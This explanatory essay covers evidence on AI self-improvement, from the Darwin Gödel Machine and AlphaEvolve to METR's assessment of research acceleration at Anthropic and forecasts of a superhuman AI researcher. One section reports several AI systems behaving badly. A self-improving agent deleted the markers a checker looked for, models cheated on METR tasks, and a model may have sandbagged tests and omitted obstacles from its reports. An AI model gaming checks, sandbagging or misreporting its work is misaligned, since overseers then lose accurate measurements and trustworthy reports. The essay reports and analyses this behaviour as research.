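Around 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. The idea has remained mostly theoretical, because hardly any useful change to a complicated program comes with such a proof. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with trial and error in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It works in a loop:

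1. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains only one. Each agent is a language model together with the code and tools that direct its work.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few offspring.
3. The parent examines records of tasks that it failed and rewrites part of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works, it enters the archive with its score.

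The first agent solved 20% of a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14% to 31%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better tools for editing files and had begun to write several solutions and choose among them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions for comparison. In one, the agent that proposed the changes never improved. In the other, the program kept no archive and always built on the latest agent. Both improved less than the full version. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their parents, so a program that kept only the current leader would have discarded them. Harris's model of self-designing AI predicts that a mediocre program can have the best descendants, and this is a small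 practical example.

People still controlled most of the loop. They had chosen the tasks, the scoring and the rule for picking parents. The agents improved how they used their language model, which stayed the same throughout, but they could not make the model itself more capable.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in the same year, applies variation and selection to programs that solve a particular problem. A person supplies a first program and an evaluator, a second program that scores proposed solutions. Language models write many variations, the evaluator scores them, and the best become the starting material for the next batch. Dong-A Ilbo describes a version that keeps the top 10% in each of tens of thousands of rounds.

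One of AlphaEvolve's results was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record was 49, from applying a 1969 method twice. In late 2025, a team that included Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on a few, and Tao began two further papers based on its findings. This test is more informative than a single success because we know how many problems the team tried.

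AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the Google Gemini models it runs on. It found a faster way to do one of the calculations involved, which cut training time by 1%. This is a real but weak instance of the loop that Good described, since it would take 69 such improvements in a row to halve the training time. People also had to notice that the calculation was worth improving and write an evaluator for it, so the method works only where somebody can turn the goal into a score.

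### Agents that train other models

Several tests in 2026 let AI systems control more of the improvement process. In one, a system called A-Evolve-Training had to improve a language model with 30 billion weights. It tried different training methods and used the results to plan its next experiments. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the system improved the model's benchmark scores modestly over four rounds.

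*RSI Arena* (2026) compared ten AI agents on a larger job. Each agent received the same base model, which predicts text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Each had six days and a fixed budget to turn the model into an assistant. The agents chose their own data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit. All ten produced a working assistant.

NVIDIA had released its own assistant version of the model, so the researchers could measure how much of NVIDIA's improvement each agent had reproduced. For example, if the base model scores 40 on a benchmark and NVIDIA's version scores 80, an agent whose model scores 70 has closed 75% of the gap. The best agent closed a median of 76% of the gap across 12 benchmarks. Human users rated its model about as highly as NVIDIA's when the NVIDIA model's reasoning mode was off and the researchers corrected for the length and formatting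 of answers.

In under a week, one agent built a product that did about as well in users' votes as a professional team's, although the team's model was not working at full strength. The agent's product scored clearly lower on benchmarks. In a second stage, the agents could use people's feedback to improve their models. The best result rose from 76% to 87%, but most agents gained little, and higher user ratings did not reliably come with better benchmark scores or safer behaviour. Each agent ran only once, so a repeat might rank them differently.

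Some systems keep the underlying model fixed and improve the rest of the system, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. *RSIAgent* (2026) let two open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, explore unfamiliar software and reuse what they had learned. On a test of computer use, the share of tasks they completed rose from 37.8% to 42.7%. With partial credit, they scored 6.4 points higher than the reported score for GPT-6 Astra, so good tools and notes can make up for a weaker model on some tasks. On a second benchmark, the share of completed tasks rose by only 1.5 points.

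*The Trinity* (2026) followed such a loop over four rounds and reported scores out of 100 on benchmarks the system practised on and on others it had not seen.

| | Practised benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 39.1 | 42.1 |
| After round 1 | 63.8 | 57.7 |
| After round 4 | 73.2 | 64.1 |

The gains on unseen benchmarks suggest that the system learned more than how to pass particular tests. But over 70% of the total improvement came in the first round, and the next three rounds together added much less. This resembles Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. The underlying model never changed, though, which limited what better tools could add, so we can't infer whether the gains would shrink as quickly in a loop that also retrained the model.

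A more direct kind of redesign appeared in November 2026. Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of much smaller models. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* compares ordinary training to natural selection and Astra's edits to genetic engineering. One of the small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, repeated itself until it reached its length limit in 93% of its answers. After about 20 hours of work, Astra proposed changes to 0.016% of the weights, or roughly 130,000 numbers, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

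The business magazine Inc. Russia explains that most of the gain came from stopping the repetition, which let the model finish its answers. The model had not learned any mathematics. The same approach did not significantly affect another small model's mathematical ability. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez thinks that Astra could do this only because its training had included earlier experiments by people. The models it edited are thousands of times smaller than Astra, so the experiment does not show that a leading model could usefully edit its own weights.

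### Speed tests and OpenAI's "High" rating

AI companies also test whether their models could speed up AI research. Since 2025, Anthropic has given its models code that trains a small language model and asked them to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Mythos Preview far exceeded that, but the estimate doesn't cover what a team of specialists could do in a month.

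A gain anywhere near 52-fold is also unlikely in a company's real training runs, because engineers have already spent years making them efficient. When AlphaEvolve improved a calculation in Gemini's training, the whole process became only 1% faster. The exercise is better for comparing successive models than for predicting how fast AI will progress.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its descriptions of five tests of self-improvement:

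- Internal Research Debugging: the model receives the code and records of failed experiments at OpenAI and has to find out what went wrong.
- KernelGen 1P: it writes a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing program, with the same output.
- NanoGPT: it reduces the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy.
- PostTrainBench Lite: it improves an already trained model at a particular task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
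- MLE-Bench Revised: it builds a machine-learning model from competition data, and OpenAI ranks the model's predictions against those of reference solutions.

The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that, on the NanoGPT test, Astra cut the training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%. Astra's changes thus made training 1.75 times as fast, and Sol's made it 1.17 times as fast. These speedups are not comparable with Anthropic's figure of 52, because the two companies started from different code.

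OpenAI then rated Astra "High" for self-improvement and Sol below that level. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "High" means that a model helps each OpenAI researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. The next level, "Critical", roughly means that a model can do AI research entirely by itself. In mid-2026, OpenAI had rated none of its GPT-5.6 models "High" in this category. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released to outside customers.

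OpenAI's high rating of its own product deserves some suspicion because it can serve as advertising. But the rating also commits OpenAI to stricter safeguards, which is a reason not to award it lightly. The bigger problem is that people had already decided what to improve in each of the five tests. Thezvi considers the tests adequate only when combined with the experience of researchers who use the model every day.

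A benchmark called TasteVal tries to measure the missing skill, judging which experiments are worth running. Therandomarchivist reports that performance has recently doubled about every three months, or 16-fold a year, on a measure based on the computing power used for experiments. On a stricter measure, the quality of the final result for a fixed budget, it has doubled every 14.6 months, or about 1.8-fold a year. Both suggest that AI models are getting better at research judgement, but the rates differ too much for TasteVal to support a confident forecast yet.

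### High scores without the intended result

All these tests rely on a score, and optimisation pressure favours whatever raises the score, including things the designers never wanted. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected dozens of examples from computer simulations of evolution in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one simulation, a researcher wanted virtual creatures to evolve ways of walking or crawling, so he selected those that moved fastest from their starting point. Some evolved into tall towers that fell over. In another, a program that was supposed to sort lists evolved to return an empty list, which is never in the wrong order.

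In a third case, digital organisms evolved something close to deception. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every new mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied too quickly. The copying rate in the main population eventually began to rise anyway, because the organisms had evolved to not copy themselves at all when they received the test environment's unchanging inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones. The organisms that spread after this change used their faster copying method only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing. Selection produced this behaviour without the organisms being aware of the test.

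Self-improving AI systems do similar things. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues wanted to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used tools. Their detection program looked for markers in the agents' records. One agent deleted the code that produced the markers and received a perfect score without solving the problem.

Gaming of this kind can make a measurement worthless. METR often summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives the three results that METR obtained by treating the cheating in different ways.

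| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, a larger difference than many real advances between models would produce.

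Scores can also be too low. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and thezvi suspects that the newer model did less than its best on some tests of dangerous biological knowledge. OpenAI also found that the newer models were more likely to omit known obstacles from their reports. A research assistant that did this could mislead the people deciding what to try next, even if its experiments were sound.

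These results therefore deserve different amounts of trust. The Riemann proof is hard to game because the statement is public and independent checkers have accepted the proof. A speed test is fairly trustworthy if someone confirms that the faster code still trains an equally good model. Scores on long, open-ended tasks are the easiest to inflate, but those tasks are the most like real research.

### Bentley's objection and the limits of short tests

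Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that it is "nonsense" to think AI will start producing better and better AIs by itself. He pointed out that evolutionary computing and reinforcement learning have refined systems through feedback for decades without any runaway improvement. In his view, real recursive self-improvement would require a system to improve its own training and hardware, and to test the results exhaustively in the real world.

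AI systems have begun to meet the first of these requirements, since the agents in *RSI Arena* chose data and trained models with little help. They have done much less with hardware. AlphaEvolve proposed a small simplification to a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but people still had to approve the design, and factories need months to produce a new chip. Bentley is right that this slows the loop, but it does not rule the loop out, because software can become far more efficient on existing chips, as assumed in the growth models.

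Bentley's point about testing is stronger. Nobody needs to try out a mathematical proof in the world, but an assistant that scores well may still fail its users. The mismatch between ratings, benchmarks and safety in *RSI Arena* is an early sign of this. Bentley was commenting on a September 2026 paper by Chinese researchers on how AI might build its own successors, and the researchers concede part of his case. They expect that people will have to supervise the process, that the computing power needed to develop and test each new model could outweigh the benefits, and that it will be hard to tell whether models are really improving or just getting better at exploiting the tests.

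The same paper ranks systems on a five-level scale, from development led mostly by people to systems that improve their own method of improvement. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, observed that responsibility would pass to machines gradually on such a scale, so people may never be able to identify the last model they built. If so, no single test will show that recursive self-improvement has gone from partial to full.

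Most of the tasks machines do best so far take a person hours or days, have a goal that someone else chose, and give quick feedback. Research includes many such tasks, so a system that does them well is useful to a laboratory. But a researcher also has to choose a question, notice when a surprising result is a mistake, and abandon a project that has made no progress after three months. Kirgis and colleagues tested some of these abilities directly, and the AI agents failed. A better test would give AI agents and human teams the same open questions and the same budget, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing who produced them. Until someone does this on a large scale, the best evidence on whether gains in short tasks make research faster will come from the companies that already use AI in their own work.

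## Measurements inside AI companies and the forecasts drawn from them

Only the companies that build the leading AI systems can see directly how much those systems speed up AI research, and they have reasons to slant what they publish. A company preparing to sell shares may want to appear to be pulling ahead, but it won't want to show competitors how. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

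METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but considered figures near 1.3 or 3 times plausible. It also judged that Anthropic's use of AI in research probably caused most of the acceleration. If so, the loop that Good described is already partly running at one company, with people still doing essential steps.

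### How METR carried out the assessment

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time equivalents. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data. According to METR's list, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of algorithms over time, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents.

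Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division.

METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access. These conflicts are smaller than Anthropic's stake in the result, but they are a reason to want evidence that others can check.

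METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic left the main conclusions in the public version but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster.

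The redacted evidence strengthened METR's belief in the doubling but did not prove it. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The team disagreed, and the headline figure is the view of most of the staff who worked on the project.

### What the index measures

The main published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Any one benchmark is useful only for a while. Early models all score near zero on it, and later models all score near 100%. An index of this kind gets round the problem by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. In the standard method, each model has an ability $C$, each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $a$, and the model's expected score is

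$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}.$$

A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. Suppose a benchmark has $D=150$ and $a=0.1$. A model with an ability of 150 scores 50% on it, and one with 160 scores 73%. But a model with 190 scores 98% and one with 200 scores 99%, so the benchmark is little help in telling those two apart. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to this state, which makes its latest ability estimates less certain than its earlier ones.

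METR fitted one line to Anthropic's scores from before October 2025 and another to its scores since. The second line rises 1.9 times as fast as the first, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A point on the index has no fixed value outside the tests, so this does not mean that the models became twice as intelligent or that they became useful twice as fast.

The tests also cover only part of what people want from AI. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani explain that well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade automatically. METR contrasts these with "messy" tasks, whose goals are harder to define. Companies can train their models directly on automatically graded tasks because every attempt yields a score to learn from, so models may improve much faster on those tasks than on the rest. The agents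 that Kirgis and colleagues tested were likewise better at engineering than at open-ended research.

The index could also miss real progress. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* mentions METR's observation that improvement in mathematics test scores has not sped up much, although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. A test made of contest problems cannot measure progress on research problems such as the Riemann hypothesis.

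### Whether the pace really doubled

The result depends on where the analyst places the bend in the trend line. In April 2026 Anthropic made a similar calculation with its scores up to Claude Mythos Preview. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Moving the bend one model later, to Opus 4.6, made the increase more than fourfold, because the line after the bend then covered only two months and a single large jump.

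METR had more recent models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, were unreleased and finished training between July and October. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and other selections of benchmarks and models. Most versions gave a result near 2, but the full range ran from 1.1, which would mean hardly any change, to 2.9.

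When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's scores from before October 2025 may understate how fast it was improving, perhaps because it was behind and then caught up, in which case part of the speed-up is not real. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic look worse by comparison than it is. 80,000 Hours reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and became convinced that it was right.

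The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but by a different method. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he argues, the rest of the line is only 1.4 times as steep as before. thezvi thinks a single jump at Mythos was a fair reading of the public models alone, but not once the unreleased ones are included, because those kept improving at the faster pace. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR did not rely mainly on the index, which is only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. That may well be true, but it doesn't address whether Ord is right about the index.

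The public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but a factor of 2 is less certain than it appears from the headlines. Even a factor of 1.4 would be a large change for a field that was already moving quickly, because it would add almost five months of progress to every year.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls the number substantially uncertain. One of its public reasons is that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers also described in interviews how AI had changed their work. One said that colleagues now find promising directions because they can try ten ideas with Claude and see which succeed. METR believes that other causes played a large role in late 2025, so the 80% applies to October 2026 and not to the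 whole year before it.

Inside AI companies, AI mostly assists people rather than working alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" in several areas.

The AI-attributable acceleration is the part of the speed-up that would disappear if researchers stopped using AI. If the rate of progress rises from 1 to 1.9 and AI causes 80% of that increase, AI adds $0.8\times0.9=0.72$, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

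| Overall speed-up | Speed-up from AI if its share is 80% | Speed-up from AI if its share is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 | 1.36 |
| 3 times | 2.60 | 1.80 |

The 40% column reflects an objection from Tadepalli. He accepts that Anthropic is progressing faster, but argues that growth in research computing power explains enough of the speed-up to bring AI's share below half.

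This can be true even though METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Training compute is what a company uses to produce a finished model, while research compute also covers the experiments that come first. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 10 for its main training run and 90 for experiments. A year later it has 400 units and uses 30 for training and 370 for experiments. If its training runs have always tripled in size each year, its training compute has not accelerated. But its researchers can run about four times as many experiments and will probably find better methods sooner. Faster growth in research compute could therefore still have caused the acceleration.

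Even with full data, there may be no single correct share of progress to credit to AI. A laboratory might have staff who can design ten experiments a week and chips that can run ten. If AI doubles the number of designs and the laboratory doubles its chips in the same month, it completes twenty experiments a week. With only one of these changes it would have stayed at ten, so each is responsible for the entire gain if we judge it by what would have happened without it. The more research labour and compute complement each other, the less we can infer from a figure such as 80% about what AI would achieve on a fixed stock of chips, which the software-only explosion depends on.

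### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter as in 2021 to 2024. It added that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what the increase implies for research, though some of his colleagues dispute his analysis. One step in his argument is that if a researcher spends half her time writing code and every result needs the same amount of code, making coding instant would only double her output of both results and code. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that people now use more code for each result, either because they choose projects that need a lot of it or because the code is longer than necessary.

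Staff surveys give even larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

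METR (2026) described another problem in a May survey of AI use. People use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. An engineer who would once have drawn two charts and now asks for forty has become much faster at making charts, but her project may not have benefited much.

A twelvefold gain for individuals is consistent with a doubling for the company. If staff work took up 55% of a project and waiting for experiments took the other 45%, making the staff work 12 times faster would cut the total time almost in half. These proportions are invented, and the polls are too crude to support a real estimate.

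In September Anthropic published a more careful measure, its R&D Automation Index, which divides the company's AI research into tasks and rates how much of each task Claude does, on a scale from Epoch AI. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* defines "leads" to mean that Claude can do most of a task from start to finish after a general instruction, while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did at least large pieces of more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, but did not operate fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* adds that more than 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering in the company at any one time.

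Other companies could reproduce the index and outsiders could audit it, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a weakness. The index also measures the share of work Claude does, which may have little to do with the pace of progress. A laboratory could hand over the least important 26% of its tasks to AI and progress no faster.

In *Research acceleration* (6 September), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks done by OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention. Like Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's describe systems that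 do a great deal of research work but still depend on people.

In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that the rate of progress had not kept climbing, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Epoch AI's public index supports his first point. Its best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear sign of a second acceleration in 2026.

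Naam wrote before METR's report and could not see Anthropic's unreleased models. But his view and METR's findings are closer than they look, because a pace that doubles once and then stays constant is not still increasing. METR fitted two straight lines, which cannot show whether the increase is continuing. It mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which would suggest that it is, but the public version of the report does not contain enough to judge that evidence. Whether the pace is still increasing matters more to the argument about self-improvement than the exact size of the speed-up. One doubling might only mean that Anthropic adopted a useful tool, while a speed-up that grows with each new model would mean that improvements in the models are accelerating their further development.

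### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had set a warning threshold in its safety policy at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The threshold's history is a good test of how far outsiders can rely on a company's account of itself.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report's conclusions about automated research were not adequately supported. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. The company published a new report in August. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic judged that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It lowered its confidence in that judgement because models had begun to reach the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

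METR also read a private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the company's overall speed-up had exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Less than 2" was accurate but less informative than "about 2" would have been.

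In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

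Anthropic's published estimates have risen since then. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, and a speed-up of 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher mainly because METR included unreleased models, so anyone who follows only released models will learn about an acceleration some months late.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. Before then, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic stated in the latest filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the line, judging by both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Like OpenAI's "High" rating, the admission may appeal to investors, but it is more believable because it also commits the company to stricter safeguards.

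The next outside assessment may be easier to check. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access similar to that of its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the METR employees can publish without prior approval and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

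### Forecasts after METR's report

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and people lose control. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was responsible for an acceleration of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario.

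The forecasters mainly predict when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Now all of them expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

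They tried several methods, most of which extend a recent trend:

| Method | Arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
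| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The five dates share much of their evidence, so they are not independent. Four depend on figures from Anthropic, either directly or through METR, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the most important single influence on their views.

The forecast also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Anthropic's index of work that Claude leads rose from about 1% to 26% in six months. A straight line through those two points reaches 51% in February 2027 and 100% about a year later. But many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the odds grow by a constant factor in each period. Here the odds rose about 35-fold, from 1 to 99 to 26 to 74, and another six months at that rate would bring the share to 92% in February 2027. We can't tell from two points which curve is right. The last few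 per cent may also take much longer than either curve implies, since people will probably hand over the easiest tasks first and leave the hardest for last.

The method that produces the earliest date deserves the most caution. The AI Futures model has many uncertain quantities, and its makers run it thousands of times with different values. To get this date, they kept only the runs in which AI-attributable acceleration reached 1.7 by November 2026 and looked at what happened next. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs had reached that level so early. Filtering the runs assumes that the true values are at the extreme end of their range, but an observation this unlikely under the model could also mean that the model is wrong.

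Lifland and colleagues discuss both possibilities, say they could not reach strong conclusions, and warn that they wrote the update quickly and may have made errors. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted arrival moved later. The forecast also depends on METR's guess about AI's share. If Tadepalli is right that the share is below half, AI alone accounts for a factor of less than 1.5, and many more of the slower runs would fit.

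Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He said he had been seriously wrong, and that the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Shlegeris now sees about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. Thezvi, who was less surprised, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

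### Older forecasts and what expert judgement is worth

The best-known survey of experts came about six months before METR's report. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events.

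Part of the gap between these dates and 2027 might come from definitions. The panel's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher needs to excel only at AI research. But AI Futures also forecasts a system better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as the panel's standard in most respects. Its members give that system a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so the two groups still disagree about timing by about twenty years.

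A September 2026 paper by 22 researchers gives a timeline much closer to that of AI Futures. According to *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper reports that in some tentative extrapolations, AI will by mid-2028 be doing research projects that take people months. The paper also came before METR's report, so the idea of early automation does not depend on METR alone.

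The leading sceptics have different objections. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He could be right and AI could still speed up AI research, because a system can greatly help researchers without being generally intelligent. The same month, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made the broader claim that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. METR's figures do not refute him, since they cover only tasks that a computer can grade, but they strengthen the argument that language models could still lead to human-level intelligence by helping researchers find a different design.

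Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says benchmark results suggest that its median expert did so substantially, and METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. This is a good reason to give less weight to very late dates, but it does not make any particular early date likely, because forecasters who have just discovered that their predictions were too slow may overcorrect. AI Futures moved its dates by more than a year in under three months, largely because of one report whose main evidence its members could not read.

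Expert judgement is most useful for showing which evidence people consider important and how much it changes their minds. Greenblatt's reaction is informative because he had named a range in advance and the result fell outside it. Such reactions are less useful as additional evidence of a speed-up, because experts who revise their forecasts after reading the same report are all relying on it. If METR's estimate is too high, all their revised forecasts will be wrong.

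Forecasts of superintelligence are also hard to score. If none has appeared by November 2027, that will neither confirm nor refute Shlegeris's one-in-three estimate. Only a long series of such forecasts could show whether the things he gives a one-in-three chance happen a third of the time, and no such series is possible for superintelligence. Forecasts about the next few months can be checked. By February 2027, Anthropic could repeat its automation count to see whether Claude leads half of the company's research or nearly all of it, and METR could refit its line with the newer models to see whether it has become steeper.

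## Observed behaviour of firms and governments: racing, restraint and the place left for people

The earliest forecasts of automated AI research assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Premise 4 likewise assumes that no counter-pressure or restraint is strong enough to stop the whole shift to machines. In 2026 AI companies dropped some promises to go slower and made others, so we can compare these promises with their actions.

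### What buyers and investors reward

The lead among AI models can change hands within weeks. On 7 September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first on its index. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5, released a week earlier, was ahead of both. In late November, thezvi quoted users who thought Google's new Gemini Neon solved problems that no other model could.

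Companies and investors are putting large sums into this race. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% on 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion in September, more than three times its 2025 level. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

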